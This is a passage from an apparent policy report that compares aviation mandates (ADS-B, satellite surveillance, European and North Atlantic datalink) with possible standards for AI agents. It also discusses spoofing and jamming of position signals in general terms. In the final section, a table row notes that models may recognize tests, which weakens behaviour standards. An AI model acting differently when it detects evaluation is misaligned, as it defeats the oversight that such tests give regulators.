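The limit on position error is the radius of a circle around the aircraft's reported position. The US rule allows at most a one in ten million chance per hour that the aircraft is outside this circle without a warning.

The United States also required a good enough position to be available 99.9% of the time, which Europe did not. Airbus reported in 2016 that its standard satellite receivers met the European requirement, but that only the one certified for the A350 met the stricter American one. Because manufacturers had not produced the equipment in time, the FAA let operators with older receivers apply for an exemption until the end of 2024.

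Australia accepted almost any working ADS-B equipment. It has no radar over much of the continent, and at first almost all of the aircraft using its ADS-B service had version 0. Greg Dunstone of Airservices Australia told Aviation Today that turning those aircraft away would have denied them the safety benefits of surveillance. Australia encouraged better equipment but required it only for aircraft built after December 2016, which needed a more modern GPS receiver. By about that time, 44% of the aircraft using the service had version 2.

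A lower requirement was reasonable for Australia because five-mile separation tolerates larger errors. It would have been a poor choice for two aircraft approaching parallel runways in Chicago. An aircraft that meets the American rule can also use the Australian service, but one that meets only Australia's rule may need a new receiver before it can fly to the United States.

### Deadlines in four places

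| | When the requirement began | Which flights it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | December 2013, then February 2017 | First flights at or above 29,000 feet, then all instrument flights |
| United States | January 2020 | Flights in the busiest airspace and most flights above 10,000 feet |
| Europe | June 2020 for older aircraft | Instrument flights by heavier or faster aircraft |
| Canada | In force by 2025 | Nearly all flights at or above 12,500 feet |

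An instrument flight is one that follows the rules for flying without relying on the view outside.

Australia was the first to require ADS-B, and it phased the requirement in. Shortly before the 2017 deadline, all of its commercial jets and more than 83% of its aircraft that fly on instruments had ADS-B, according to Aviation Today. Exemptions allowed some aircraft without it to fly below 29,000 feet until late 2019, according to the US business aviation association (NBAA, 2019). AVweb's *Australia ADS-B Plan Comes as U.S. Weighs Part 108 Right-of-Way* describes a proposal to extend the requirement to most aircraft from 2028, with a government rebate for owners who install the equipment early.

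Europe originally required ADS-B on new aircraft from January 2015 and on older ones from December 2017. According to NBAA (2014), the European Commission announced in August 2014 that it would postpone these dates to June 2016 and June 2020. With the first deadline less than five months away, experts estimated that only a small percentage of affected aircraft had the equipment. The EU later exempted aircraft that first received a certificate of airworthiness before June 1995 and those due to leave service by October 2025, according to *ADS-B Update 2025* (2025), a guide from Universal Aviation, which helps operators plan international flights.

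The United States kept its ADS-B deadline. It gave aircraft owners almost ten years to comply and told them not to expect a delay like Europe's. Operators of aircraft without ADS-B can still get permission for a single flight through a website, but the FAA may refuse those who ask routinely.

That firmness came despite doubt about whether the rule was worth the money. Discounting future amounts at 3% a year, the FAA estimated costs of $2.74 billion to $5.47 billion and benefits of $3.98 billion to $5.03 billion, so the result could range from a net gain of $2.29 billion to a net loss of $1.49 billion. At 7%, the range ran from a gain of $0.59 billion to a loss of $2.02 billion. Many airlines and manufacturers argued that most of the benefit would come from displaying other aircraft's signals in the cockpit, which the rule did not require. Owners of small aircraft complained of high costs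 and little benefit, and the government later offered them a $500 rebate.

The FAA, by contrast, opposed waiting for owners to act voluntarily. Controllers cannot rely on ADS-B unless all the aircraft in an area have it, and the agency considered it unreasonable to maintain two main surveillance systems indefinitely. A deadline was a way to end the period in which early buyers pay for a signal that controllers cannot yet fully use.

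Canada's requirement conflicted with the American one over where to put an antenna. In 2007 the FAA proposed requiring antennas on both the top and bottom of each aircraft. It dropped the idea in the final rule because one on the bottom is enough for ground stations. Canada then chose to receive the signal by satellite, which works best with an antenna on top. In 2019 AOPA found only three ADS-B transponders suitable for light aircraft that supported two antennas. It advised some owners to consider waiting for Canada's final decision, even though the US deadline was nine months away.

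Canada now accepts either two antennas or a single one that transmits both up and down. It had planned to start extending the requirement in 2023 to lower airspace, where more small aircraft fly. By 2025 it had postponed the extension until at least 2028, according to Universal Aviation. The two countries used the same frequency and message format, and both accepted version 2. But an owner could still comply with one country's rule and fail the other's because the receivers were in different places.

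### Skipping radar

CANSO (2019), the trade association for air navigation providers, estimated that ground systems left about 70% of the world's airspace without real-time surveillance. Most of that airspace is over ocean, but some is over deserts, forests and poor countries with few radars.

ADS-B ground stations are one way to fill the gaps. They are easier to install in remote places than most radars because they only receive signals. Australia used them for surveillance across its interior. Each station still needs a site, power and a data connection, and none can cover the middle of an ocean.

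Satellites can receive ADS-B signals without receiver sites on the ground. Aireon, a company that sells ADS-B data, has receivers on the 66 operational satellites of the communications company Iridium, the last of which reached orbit in January 2019. The receivers pick up the ordinary 1090 signal, so any aircraft with suitable ADS-B equipment can use the service without a special satellite transmitter, as Aviation Week's *Space-Based Aireon System Revolutionizing Air Traffic Management* explains.

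The largest African user is ASECNA, an agency that provides air traffic control for 17 African states, including Senegal, Niger, Chad and Madagascar. It wanted to monitor remote parts of Niger, Chad and Congo as well as large areas of ocean. Aviation Week's *ASECNA to explore space surveillance for remote air traffic management* also mentions the fallout the agency faced after Air France flight 447 crashed in the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Aireon (2019) announced that its service would cover all six of ASECNA's airspace regions from 1 January 2020, and that more than half of African airspace would then have real-time surveillance for the first time.

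The US requirement began that same month, so states with some of the world's thinnest radar coverage obtained ADS-B reception as early as the United States made the signal compulsory. However, reception is useful only for aircraft that broadcast. Most international airliners had the equipment because Europe, the United States and others required it, but owners of small local aircraft often had less reason to buy it.

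South Africa shows how long the second half can take. Its air navigation provider signed an agreement with Aireon in 2016 to cover areas where ground equipment would be too expensive, and the provider's chief executive spoke of a chance to "leap-frog the industry", according to Engineering News' *SA air traffic agency signs deal for regional space-based control system*. The country did not require ADS-B in its upper airspace until June 2025.

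India combined satellite tracking with an equipment requirement. From January 2019, aircraft needed ADS-B to fly at or above 29,000 feet on certain routes, but NBAA notes that those without it could fly the same routes at lower altitudes. Jets burn more fuel at lower altitudes, so airlines had a reason to buy the equipment without facing a ban. Aireon's customer list shows India's airports authority already using the satellite service, along with providers in Singapore and Iceland. India has its own radars, so the satellites mainly extend its coverage, particularly over the ocean.

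### Who pays and who controls the service

Aireon advertises satellite reception as needing no ground equipment and no major upfront investment from the customer. This suits a government that cannot borrow to build a radar network. Air navigation providers instead pay a continuing charge, which they can pass on to airlines.

Airlines have challenged such charges. In a submission to the UK competition regulator, IATA asked for refunds to airlines that had paid higher fees for crossing the Atlantic. It also asked for a comparison of rival technologies and suppliers, with a full cost-benefit analysis, before any new charge. Supporters can point to savings of up to $300 per transatlantic flight, which CANSO attributes to better routes, speeds and altitudes. These savings depend on traffic. A provider with few flights has to spread the cost of the service over fewer airlines and may have little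 congestion to relieve.

A state that buys reception also has less control than one that owns a radar. L3Harris runs Aireon's ground facilities from Herndon, Virginia, and Iridium controls the satellites from nearby Leesburg. Iridium and air navigation providers in Canada, Ireland, Italy and Denmark were Aireon's partners in 2019. The ASECNA states were customers with no comparable stake.

A supplier's ownership can change without its customers' agreement. *Rocket Lab’s End-to-End Vision Comes Into Focus With ‘Transformative’ Iridium Deal* (Jewett, 2026) reports that the space company Rocket Lab moved to acquire Iridium in June 2026. Nothing suggests that a new owner would want to cut off African controllers. But if a supplier raised its prices or stopped the service, ASECNA would have to find another source of data or return to pilots' position reports in areas without ground coverage. CANSO's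 *ASECNA continues enhancement of the single African sky using Aireon’s space-based ADS-B* praises the agency for "eliminating the reliance on ground-based surveillance". Keeping some ground stations would cost more but would give the agency an alternative in a dispute.

### Missing authentication

No field in an ADS-B message proves who sent it. The checksum detects accidental errors, but anyone can calculate a valid checksum for a false message. An attacker with a suitable transmitter could copy a real aircraft's address or make a nonexistent aircraft appear on a controller's screen.

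In 2010 the FAA concluded that ADS-B was no easier to fake or jam than the transponder replies that secondary radar already used, and that such attacks were very rare. It rejected encrypting ADS-B because this would "unnecessarily limit its use internationally". Every country's receivers would have needed the keys to read the signal.

Unlike encryption, a digital signature could leave the message readable and still prove who sent it. But a common type of signature takes 512 bits, and each ADS-B message has only 56 bits for content, so one signature would fill ten messages on a frequency that is already busy. Receivers would also need a trustworthy list of keys for aircraft from every state. Some registers already struggle to prevent duplicate addresses, and managing secret keys would be harder.

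The FAA's main protection was to compare ADS-B with other sources. Its software would flag a discrepancy if an aircraft's broadcast position didn't match anything on radar. To make this comparison possible, and to have a backup, the FAA planned to keep all its primary radars, along with 150 secondary radars for aircraft between airports and about 40 more around busy airports.

Several receivers can also check the position in a broadcast by comparing when the signal reaches each of them. Radio waves travel about 300 meters in a millionth of a second, so small differences in arrival time show where the transmitter is. Europe was installing more than 750 ADS-B ground stations in 25 states, some of them for systems that use this method. Satellites with overlapping coverage can in principle do the same. A single ground station cannot make this comparison, and a state that skipped radar has no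 other source to check the reported positions against.

### Jamming and spoofing of satellite signals

An attacker can also interfere with the positioning signal that the aircraft receives. Jamming drowns out the signal, while spoofing replaces it with an imitation that makes the aircraft miscalculate its position.

ADS-B handles jamming better than spoofing. A jammed aircraft either reports that its position has become less reliable, which US rules require within 12 seconds, or stops reporting a position. A spoofed aircraft may broadcast its real address with a false position and report it as accurate. A digital signature would not solve this because the aircraft would sign the false position itself.

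IATA received 67% more reports of jamming and 193% more reports of spoofing in 2025 than in 2023, according to the Cyprus Mail. Some of the increase may come from airlines reporting more consistently, but the problem was serious enough for governments to take up at ICAO's 2025 Assembly. Asian Aviation's *ICAO Assembly News in Brief* (2025) reports that the Assembly condemned North Korea and Russia for interference from their territory, which it considered a breach of the Chicago Convention. The interference had continued even though ICAO's Council had repeatedly expressed concern.

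Technical remedies are also coming. Receivers that use several satellite systems and more than one frequency are harder to disrupt. *Skyband brings Iridium PNT into the cockpit as M100 enters production* (Kirby, 2026) describes a navigation device that resists GPS jamming and spoofing by using signals from Iridium's satellites. In October 2026, the device was in production and close to its first approval for installation on an aircraft.

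A state that relies on satellite reception would still have a weak point, because the Iridium satellites that give aircraft an alternative source of position also carry Aireon's receivers. If those satellites failed, aircraft could lose that source and controllers could stop receiving their position reports. The FAA decided in 2010 that a backup for satellite positioning could not depend on satellites. It could afford to apply that principle because it already owned hundreds of radars.

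### Exceptions and the shared identifier

Some states have adopted ADS-B without fully requiring it. According to Universal Aviation, China's rules call for it in "ADS-B control airspace", but as of January 2025 the rules did not define that airspace, and officials said they were not enforcing the requirement. Seychelles, another of Aireon's African customers, indefinitely postponed a requirement due to take effect in June 2020. Malaysia was still running trials, although it already gave lower priority to aircraft without ADS-B in part of its oceanic airspace.

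These exceptions do little harm elsewhere. An airliner keeps the same address over China, Seychelles and Malaysia, and any state with a receiver can read it. A government that delays its own requirement mainly gives up some efficiency and safety in its own airspace. Exceptions should work this way in a coordination problem, and this helps explain why the address system has lasted despite differing deadlines, versions and accuracy limits.

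Neglecting the address register is different because it can endanger other countries' aircraft. If Kenya failed to notice that two of its airliners shared an address, the collision-avoidance system on an Indian aircraft near them might not work properly. India could do little except report the error. The 2024 amendment put more duties on the registering states for this reason, though the rule still depends on officials having the time to check.

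States share an aircraft identifier despite unequal infrastructure, and satellites have let some of them receive it without building a radar network. But states differ greatly in their ability to check whether the signal is accurate. A controller in Chicago can compare a suspicious broadcast with radar, while one in N'Djamena may have only the broadcast and what the pilot says over the radio.

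## Whether a communication standard can be required before networks are ready

Datalink, the exchange of text messages between controllers and pilots, needs compatible systems at both ends and a network that carries messages both ways, unlike ADS-B, which lets an aircraft broadcast its position without needing a reply. Like other protocols, datalink is hard to introduce because airlines and control centers each gain little until the other is ready. Europe tried to solve this by setting deadlines for both, but its network performed so badly that the European Commission postponed the main deadline by five years. Over the North Atlantic, airlines used datalink voluntarily for more than a decade before states began to require it.

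### A climb instruction by text

Suppose an airliner is about to enter airspace that a German control center manages, and the controller wants it to climb.

1. The crew logs on to the center. The aircraft's message identifies the flight and lists the datalink software it supports. The center matches the message to a flight plan, so that one flight's instructions do not go to another, and then opens a connection.
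2. The controller selects the flight on a screen and sends "climb to flight level 360", or about 36,000 feet. A chime sounds in the cockpit and the text appears.
3. The pilot reads the instruction and presses a button to answer "wilco" (will comply), "unable" or "standby". The controller sees the answer, and the aircraft climbs.
4. At the edge of its airspace, the center passes the connection to the next one and tells the crew which voice frequency to use.

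On voice radio, the pilot repeats the instruction aloud, and the controller has to notice any mistake. Only one person can speak on a channel at a time, which limits how many flights a controller can handle. Datalink messages are too slow for urgent instructions, so voice remains necessary, but they can help when voice fails. If a stuck microphone blocks a channel, the controller can text every connected aircraft on it and ask the crews to check their microphones.

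If the link drops after step 2, the controller may not know whether the pilot received the instruction and has to ask by voice. A bulletin from the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2014), describes procedures under which the crew then stays on voice until the next planned connection, often on the next flight. A fault of a few seconds can therefore end datalink use for the rest of the flight.

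### FANS 1/A and the Aeronautical Telecommunication Network

Oceanic flights needed datalink most. Far from land, crews relied on high-frequency voice radio, which is noisy and usually goes through an operator who relays messages to the controller. In the 1990s Boeing and then Airbus developed datalink systems that used ACARS, a network that had carried airlines' company messages, such as departure times, since 1978. By then ACARS could reach aircraft by satellite. The two systems became known together as FANS 1/A, from "Future Air Navigation System".

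ICAO meanwhile designed the Aeronautical Telecommunication Network (ATN) specifically for air traffic services. Europe adopted a first version, Baseline 1, for flights over land. Aircraft connect to it through VHF Data Link Mode 2 (VDL2), a digital radio link to ground stations.

| | FANS 1/A | ATN Baseline 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ACARS, which airlines already used | A new network for air traffic services |
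| Main use | Oceans and US domestic airspace | European airspace above 28,500 feet |
| Reach | Worldwide, with satellites | Within range of ground stations |
| Main advantage | Many long-haul aircraft already had it, and it also sends automatic position reports | Better checks that a message arrives intact and on time |
| Main drawback | Slower, and early versions could not reject a late message | Airlines and control centers both had to buy new systems |

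Late messages matter because an instruction to climb may be safe when a controller sends it but dangerous five minutes later. FANS was good enough over the ocean, where aircraft are far apart and exchange few messages, but a controller handling traffic over Germany may send many instructions in an hour and needs quick answers.

FANS and ATN use different networks and encode their messages differently, so an aircraft with only FANS cannot log on to a center that supports only ATN. An airline that flies to New York and within Europe would ideally equip its aircraft with both, but then it has more software to certify and maintain, and its crews have two sets of procedures to learn. Aviation Today's *Finding Commonality in Air-Ground Data Communication Strategies* counts the need to carry both systems among the economic problems that US and European planners have to solve.

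### Europe's mandate

*Commission Regulation (EC) No 29/2009* (2009) made datalink compulsory for instrument flights above 28,500 feet. The European Commission's main reason was that voice channels were becoming congested. It also argued that datalink would add enough capacity only if at least 75% of flights had it. The FAA made a similar case for requiring ADS-B.

The Commission exempted most aircraft that already had FANS because it thought a second system would not be worth the expense. For the rest, it chose ATN running over VDL2, which it called the only validated solution. Its dates happened to be close to those for the North Atlantic, where states were phasing in a FANS requirement.

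| Date | Europe | North Atlantic |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2013 | Control centers in 16 mostly western regions, and aircraft new since 2011 | Two tracks |
| 5 February 2015 | Centers in 16 more regions, and older aircraft | The main track system, from 35,000 to 39,000 feet |
| 7 December 2017 | | The same heights across the region |
| 5 February 2018 | New date for all centers | |
| 30 January 2020 | | From 29,000 to 41,000 feet |
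| 5 February 2020 | New date for aircraft | |

The European system was allowed one disconnection per 100 hours of use. Avionics Today's *New Study Recommends Path Forward for CPDLC in Europe* (2016) reports that a later study, ELSA, measured an average of 20. If disconnections occur at random, a flight using datalink for two hours has a 33% chance of at least one disconnection at the measured rate, compared with 2% at the permitted rate. A controller with 15 connected aircraft would lose about three connections an hour instead of one every six or seven hours.

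Some centers responded with "white lists", which limited datalink to aircraft with particular equipment. The Commission asked EASA to investigate, and the agency reported in April 2014 that it could not find a single cause. It attributed the disconnections to a combination of radio conditions and the use of one frequency for the whole system. The disconnections also added to pilots' and controllers' workload, which could affect safety. In May EASA recommended that crews return to voice communication if the link kept failing.

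*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/310* (2015) postponed the deadlines on 26 February, three weeks after the one for older aircraft had passed. It gave control centers until 2018 and aircraft until 2020, so the ground network would be ready two years before airlines had to use it. Under the original plan, centers in the 16 regions that joined later had the same deadline as older aircraft.

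The delay cost the most to airlines that had complied early. If an airline spent a hypothetical $50,000 per aircraft in 2015 and could have invested that money at 5% a year, waiting until 2020 would cost it about $14,000 per aircraft, or $1.4 million for a fleet of 100, before any repairs. The Commission noted that existing rules allowed states to consider whether airlines had equipped their aircraft early when setting air traffic charges or allocating departure slots.

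### Where the faults lay

ELSA drew on more than 400 flights and 3 million exchanges between aircraft and the ground, along with simulations and stress tests. It shows more clearly than the 2014 investigation how much each part of the system contributed.

The radio network was overloaded in places. Air traffic messages and airlines' own messages shared a single VDL2 frequency. Aircraft switched between ground stations much more often both where coverage was poor and in congested areas with many stations, so building more stations would not necessarily have helped. EASA concluded that performance could reach an acceptable level only if the network used several frequencies.

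The aircraft equipment mattered more than EASA first suggested. With the best equipment, disconnections fell below four per 100 hours even before anyone made ELSA's other recommended changes. That is at least 80% below the average, though possibly still almost four times the limit. About 60% of the aircraft with equipment from the main suppliers needed upgrades to reach this level.

Some of the equipment problem came from the standard itself. ELSA attributed the differences between products to flexible guidelines, which let manufacturers build systems that varied in how reliably they stayed connected. Testing each product on its own would probably have missed the effect of thousands of aircraft sharing a frequency. The mandate also tied the law to a particular edition of a technical document, so when engineers dropped one type of pilot message from the required set, the Commission had to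 amend the law through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/208* (2020).

Uneven national deployment was a separate problem, which reduced the value of connections but did not break them. SESAR's *ATM Master Plan Level 3 Implementation Report 2022* (2022), from the EU's air traffic modernization program, puts completion at 64% and lists five EU members as late. Some providers blamed the pandemic's effect on their finances, while others were waiting for new control systems or for approval to use them. Several also said they could not get the full benefit until neighboring centers had datalink.

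### Performance after the new deadlines

Network companies and manufacturers made many of the recommended changes. In 50SkyShades' *Single European Sky steps closer thanks to SITAONAIR's multi-frequency datalink upgrade*, one network provider announced that it had spent 18 months extending its European service to several frequencies. EASA (2019) told airlines that their equipment also had to support more than one frequency.

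More aircraft also had datalink. About 40% of daily flights in Europe had ATN equipment in 2016, and Carey's *Data-Link Mandates Come Due* gives an official estimate that 66% of aircraft would have it in 2020. The first figure is a share of flights and the second a share of aircraft, so they are not directly comparable, but the estimate was still below the Commission's original target of 75% of flights.

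The exemptions had also grown. The United Kingdom kept a later version of *Commission Regulation (EC) No 29/2009* in its own law after leaving the EU. That version exempts aircraft from before 1995, aircraft that had FANS before 2018, and aircraft with up to 19 passenger seats that entered service before the 2020 deadline.

Four years after that deadline, EASA reported in *AF6 Industrialisation and Readiness* (2024) that the VDL2 network "continually performs below requirements", although it supports limited use. Maastricht's control center and the Swiss and German providers still kept lists of the aircraft they would accept, so an airline could install certified equipment, comply with the law and still be unable to log on. EASA wanted national authorities to limit the lists to justified cases.

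EASA found that only the control centers in Maastricht, Karlsruhe, Cyprus and France required crews of datalink-capable aircraft to log on. Airlines can therefore comply with a law that requires the equipment without moving many messages from voice to text.

By the end of 2024, 33 of the 55 states in ICAO's European region were using VDL2 for datalink, according to ICAO's *ASBU Implementation Monitoring Report*. The region extends to Central Asia and parts of North Africa, so the total includes states that the EU mandate never covered. The total also combines single-frequency and multi-frequency systems, so it doesn't show how well VDL2 works.

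### The North Atlantic

States around the North Atlantic agreed in 1997 to begin using FANS, mainly to improve safety and reduce the load on high-frequency voice radio (ICAO, 2010). They first required it in 2013, on only two of the tracks that organize traffic across the ocean. Later phases extended the requirement to more of the ocean and then to more altitudes.

By the time the requirement spread, most flights already had datalink. *FANS in the North Atlantic*, a set of slides from before the 2015 phase, reports that about 65% of flights through Shanwick, the eastern part of the ocean, were using FANS, and predicts that 87% would have the equipment in 2015.

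Equipped aircraft can fly closer together, which lets more of them use the most efficient routes and heights. ICAO's *NAT OPS Bulletin 2025-001* (2025) lists a working datalink connection among the conditions for this reduced spacing. Both aircraft in a neighboring pair generally need it. If equipped aircraft are spread randomly, both aircraft in a pair have datalink 42% of the time when 65% of all aircraft have it, and 76% when 87% do. A requirement at that stage got the remaining aircraft equipped and greatly increased the benefit to airlines that had already paid for the equipment.

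The rule also let airlines without the required equipment keep flying below 29,000 feet or above 41,000 feet after January 2020, and controllers might let them climb or descend through the restricted heights if traffic allowed. NBAA (2019) warned operators that such flights might not get the route and height they requested. The FAA's *North Atlantic Data Link Mandate* (2020) notes that the airspace controlled from New York was exempt altogether. As with India's ADS-B rule, the extra fuel burned at lower heights gave airlines a reason to install the equipment.

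The comparison with Europe is not entirely fair, because the Atlantic has few control centers and most of its traffic is long-haul aircraft, which can spread the cost of equipment over many flight hours. Crews also send far fewer messages there than they would over Germany. FANS might have failed too if Europe had required it for thousands of short flights on one crowded frequency.

### Voluntary use in the United States

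The United States chose FANS for domestic flights because many airliners already had it. It did not require airlines to use datalink on those flights, although the FAA helped pay for some of the equipment. In 2016 the FAA began to offer datalink at airports for departure clearances, which set out the route a flight must follow. This was a safer place to start than busy airspace, because an aircraft at the gate can wait if the connection fails. Each airline also benefits from its own equipment even if other airlines have none.

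The service for aircraft in flight began in 2019. By December 2024, datalink was available at 65 airports and 19 of the 20 main control centers in the continental United States, though two of the centers used it only part of the time. In October 2024, 41% of airline flights through the centers used it. The FAA's *NAC Data Comm* (2024) estimates that, compared with voice radio, datalink had saved the centers 7.2 million minutes of radio time over 9.1 million flights, about 48 seconds a flight. It estimates that datalink also prevented 1.8 million mistakes in repeating instructions, about one for every five flights.

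The voluntary approach did not prevent delays. The FAA had intended to offer the first services at every continental center by the end of 2019 but moved the date to the second quarter of 2025. It blamed the pandemic, faults in aircraft equipment, and faults in the connection between aircraft and the ground. It restarted the program in March 2022. In late 2024, 16% of the aircraft in a group of eight US airlines were using datalink but still needed repairs or updates, and another 3% had stopped using it because of faults.

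Airlines also waited for functions that had helped persuade them to buy the equipment. The FAA had planned to settle the design and budget for additional services in 2021, but by 2024 it expected to do so at the end of 2029. A voluntary program, like a postponed mandate, can leave early buyers with less than they paid for. But US airlines were at least using the basic service while they waited. In Europe in 2016, very few of the more than 4,500 aircraft that could connect to the network used it to communicate with controllers.

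### The South Atlantic and Central Asia

Cape Verde and Senegal help control air traffic on the ocean route between Europe and South America. Like other states with few radio stations, they can use FANS because satellites carry the messages and a network company can supply the connection. They still need a system for their controllers, training and a budget for the messages, but they do not have to build radio stations across an ocean.

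It also needs to know whether the service works. ICAO's *SAT/FIT/9 Final Report* records a decision that states along the route should send monthly performance data to a shared monitoring agency, which they could take from their own control systems or from the network company. The request does not show that every state sent the data or that performance was good.

In Central Asia, links between control centers are a more immediate problem than equipment on aircraft. Each center has to pass a flight's details, including its logon, to the next center, or the crew may need to log on again after crossing the border. At the end of 2024, Kyrgyzstan was exchanging flight data automatically with at least one neighbor but had not finished connecting to the others. Tajikistan expected to begin in 2025 or 2026. Uzbekistan had a modern data network between its ground facilities, while Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan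 and Tajikistan planned theirs for 2026 to 2028. Requiring aircraft to carry datalink would achieve little there until the centers can hand flights to one another.

### Gateways and mixed equipment

A gateway would let an ATN center and a FANS aircraft communicate by translating each message. This is easy for messages that exist in both systems, such as "climb to flight level 360". If only one system has a message, the gateway has to reject it or replace it with a similar one, and a slightly different instruction can be dangerous. A translator between Agent2Agent and China's agent protocols would also have more difficulty with messages that only one side has.

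Translation also interferes with safety checks. ATN adds a code to each message so that the receiver can detect any change. A gateway has to change the message to translate it, so it must verify the original code and create a new one in the other format. If a software error produces the wrong instruction, the new code will match that instruction and the receiver will not detect the error. The gateway therefore needs nearly as much testing as the control system.

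Engineers reduced this risk by letting one control system support both families and by limiting FANS aircraft to messages with a clear equivalent. RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, published a joint standard for this. The controller sees one list of flights, and software chooses the right format for each. Airlines avoid the cost of a second system, but each center must maintain two sets of software and train staff on the differences. A small state with a few dozen datalink flights a day may sensibly use voice for one group instead.

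Mixed equipment is tolerable because every airliner has a voice radio, so a failed datalink logon is an inconvenience rather than an emergency. Voice radio also weakens the reason to fix the problem, since a control center that postpones its datalink system can still handle every flight.

### Progress toward a common successor

US and European planners have largely agreed on a replacement for both families. Aviation Today (2018) describes a joint plan to run a new set of services, Baseline 2, over a network based on internet protocols. In a later white paper with the FAA, Airbus and Boeing, EASA proposed to modernize and harmonize aviation's data communications by 2035. FlightGlobal reports that EASA considers the present technologies "fragmented" and "not always interoperable".

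Europe again has the earliest legal deadline. Under the rule EASA described in January 2024, aircraft that are new from 31 December 2027 and fly above 28,500 feet must be able to send controllers their predicted flight path. This is only one part of Baseline 2, and EASA did not plan to require the full set of text messages at the same time, partly because the change would be expensive for many business aircraft.

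Some of the earlier problems could recur. EASA expected the load on VDL2 to grow after 2028 as more aircraft sent flight paths over it. Manufacturers preferred the October 2023 revision of the standard, while EASA's draft requirements recognized the previous one, and some companies doubted they could meet the deadline with either. Airlines complained that ground systems usually arrive after the aircraft equipment. The rule covers only what aircraft must carry, so it does not require crews to log on.

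Iris, a satellite alternative to VDL2, has also moved slowly. EASA certified its provider in July 2023, and easyJet planned to try the service on up to 14 aircraft. Continuous coverage of the airline's routes required agreements with 14 air navigation providers. Delays in signing these agreements postponed the trial and cut the first group to two aircraft.

The United States is further from a deadline. According to Ground News' *FAA seeks industry feedback on future domestic datalink services* (2025), the FAA asked companies in August 2025 how to move domestic datalink toward internet protocols while keeping VDL2 reliable. Airlines will therefore have to keep using FANS and ATN well into the 2030s, even if the 2035 target holds.

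### Mandates, benefits and gateways compared

The North Atlantic has the best record with datalink mandates. States let airlines use a working system, gave equipped aircraft better access to busy routes, and made datalink compulsory only after most flights had it. This shows that a mandate can complete the adoption of a network that already works, though the same schedule might not have worked in continental Europe, which was harder to serve.

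Europe had a stronger reason for a mandate, because capacity depended on most flights having datalink. But it erred by setting binding dates for thousands of aircraft before anyone had shown that the network could support them. A smaller start at Maastricht and a few neighboring centers, with published disconnection rates, might have exposed the problem while it was still cheap to fix. A voluntary start could also have stalled well below 75%, however, because airlines would have had little reason to pay for relief that every other airline would share.

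Starting with benefits works best when an airline gains from its own equipment, as with a departure clearance at an American airport, and less well when the gain depends on what others install. Gateways and centers that support both families help in either case, because they keep aircraft with older equipment in the system. However, they do not improve an unreliable radio link, and each adds a system that someone has to maintain for decades.

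Regulators could combine these lessons by tying the deadline to performance. For example, airlines might have two years to equip their aircraft after the network, with most of the planned aircraft connected, has stayed below one disconnection per 100 hours for six months. Airlines and manufacturers would dislike not knowing the date in advance, since they schedule work on aircraft years ahead. A slow control center could also delay the rule for everyone. Setting a fixed deadline for the ground network, followed by a conditional one for aircraft, would limit both problems.

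## How far the aviation record applies to AI agents

Agents differ from aircraft in several ways that could make ICAO's methods unsuitable for them. The table lists six differences and how much each weakens the case for the three kinds of agent standard.

| Difference from aviation | Identification | Communication | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators can copy, split and merge agents | Moderate | Little | Serious |
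| Agents enter a country without passing a border | Moderate | Little | Serious |
| Agent software changes within weeks | Little | Moderate | Serious |
| A few companies run the most capable agents | Little | Moderate | Mixed |
| Hostile operators can refuse to identify themselves | Serious | Little | Serious |
| Models may recognize tests | None | None | Serious |

### Copies, splits and mergers

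When two airliners broadcast the same address, someone has to correct the fault, but a thousand copies of a booking agent may share one identifier by design. If one copy overbooks, the identifier doesn't show which one, and canceling the identifier would stop the other 999 too. An operator could also split an agent in two and stop using the one with the bad record.

Aviation offers a partial model for agents. A type certificate covers an aircraft's design, and each aircraft built to that design also needs its own certificate of airworthiness. Agent standards could similarly use a long-lived identifier for each version of an agent and the company responsible for it, and give each running copy a short-lived credential that points to that identifier. Agents created by a split or merger would have to list the agents they came from. Wasi and colleagues include a limited version of this requirement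 in their risk manifest. A model that learned from a larger "teacher" model must link to the teacher's file, but only to account for the energy used in training.

Copying is therefore mostly a record-keeping problem for identification, but it is a more serious problem for behavior standards. Exact copies can share a test result. Copies with different instructions, tools or memories may act differently, so someone has to decide how much change requires a new test.

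### No border to cross

When Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines, the airlines had no way around the decision. AI agents are harder to block because they don't need landing slots to operate in another country. The World Internet Conference argues that a single country's rules can't easily constrain AI, even though no country can remain unaffected by it.

An AI agent's closest equivalent to a border is the point where it needs something from someone else. The Nairobi agent can't book a table until the restaurant's software confirms it, and it can't pay until a bank moves the money. Hadfield and colleagues propose asking agents for more information before riskier actions, such as opening a bank account, renting AI chips or synthesizing biological materials. A government can require banks and laboratories in its territory to make these checks even if it has no power over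 the agent's operator. But Hadfield and colleagues warn that if the checks on payments are too strict, agents may turn to cryptocurrencies, which have no identity check and no way to reverse a payment.

The lack of a border makes identification more useful but harder to enforce. The Brussels think tank CEPS argues in *AI agents cannot be governed without their own digital identity* (2026) that rules on agents' behavior are unreliable unless others can identify and trace the agents. It also points out that EU law on digital identity still assumes that only people and organizations take part in digital life. The argument is convincing for an unknown foreign agent but too strong as a general rule, because a government can fine a company that it knows released a careless agent even if the agent carried no identifier. Enforcement is hardest when the harm happens in one country and the company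 is in another.

### Standards that change more slowly than software

ICAO's 2022 amendment on airports took almost eight months from adoption to application, not counting drafting. According to Hadfield and colleagues, the speed at which agents can learn certain skills has been doubling every three months. At that rate, it would grow about sixfold in eight months, so a test that was demanding when a committee adopted it could be easy by the time states applied it.

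But the parts of a standard can change at different speeds, as the fields of the ADS-B message have. An agent standard could keep the same identifier format for a decade while experts update a separate list of test scenarios every few months. Wasi and colleagues recommend modular, versioned protocols for much the same reason.

Frequent updates are hardest on states with little capacity, many of which cannot keep their regulations current even at aviation's slower pace. A government could avoid constant redrafting by passing a law that refers to the latest version of the test list. But this would let an outside committee change the country's rules, which some legal systems restrict.

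### A few companies run the most capable agents

ICAO's system assumes that many states each supervise their own airlines, but most countries have no company that trains the most capable AI models. An Ethiopian regulator, for example, would mainly audit businesses that rent a model from an American or Chinese company and have limited control over how it behaves. If the United States and China stayed out of a behavior standard, the other states would have little influence over the models themselves.

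Aviation is also more concentrated than ICAO's membership suggests. Airbus and Boeing build most of the world's large airliners, and smaller regulators largely rely on American or European approval of the design. Correcting one fault in a widely used design therefore makes many airlines safer. States can still ground an aircraft approved elsewhere. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, the second such crash in under five months, China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the United States did.

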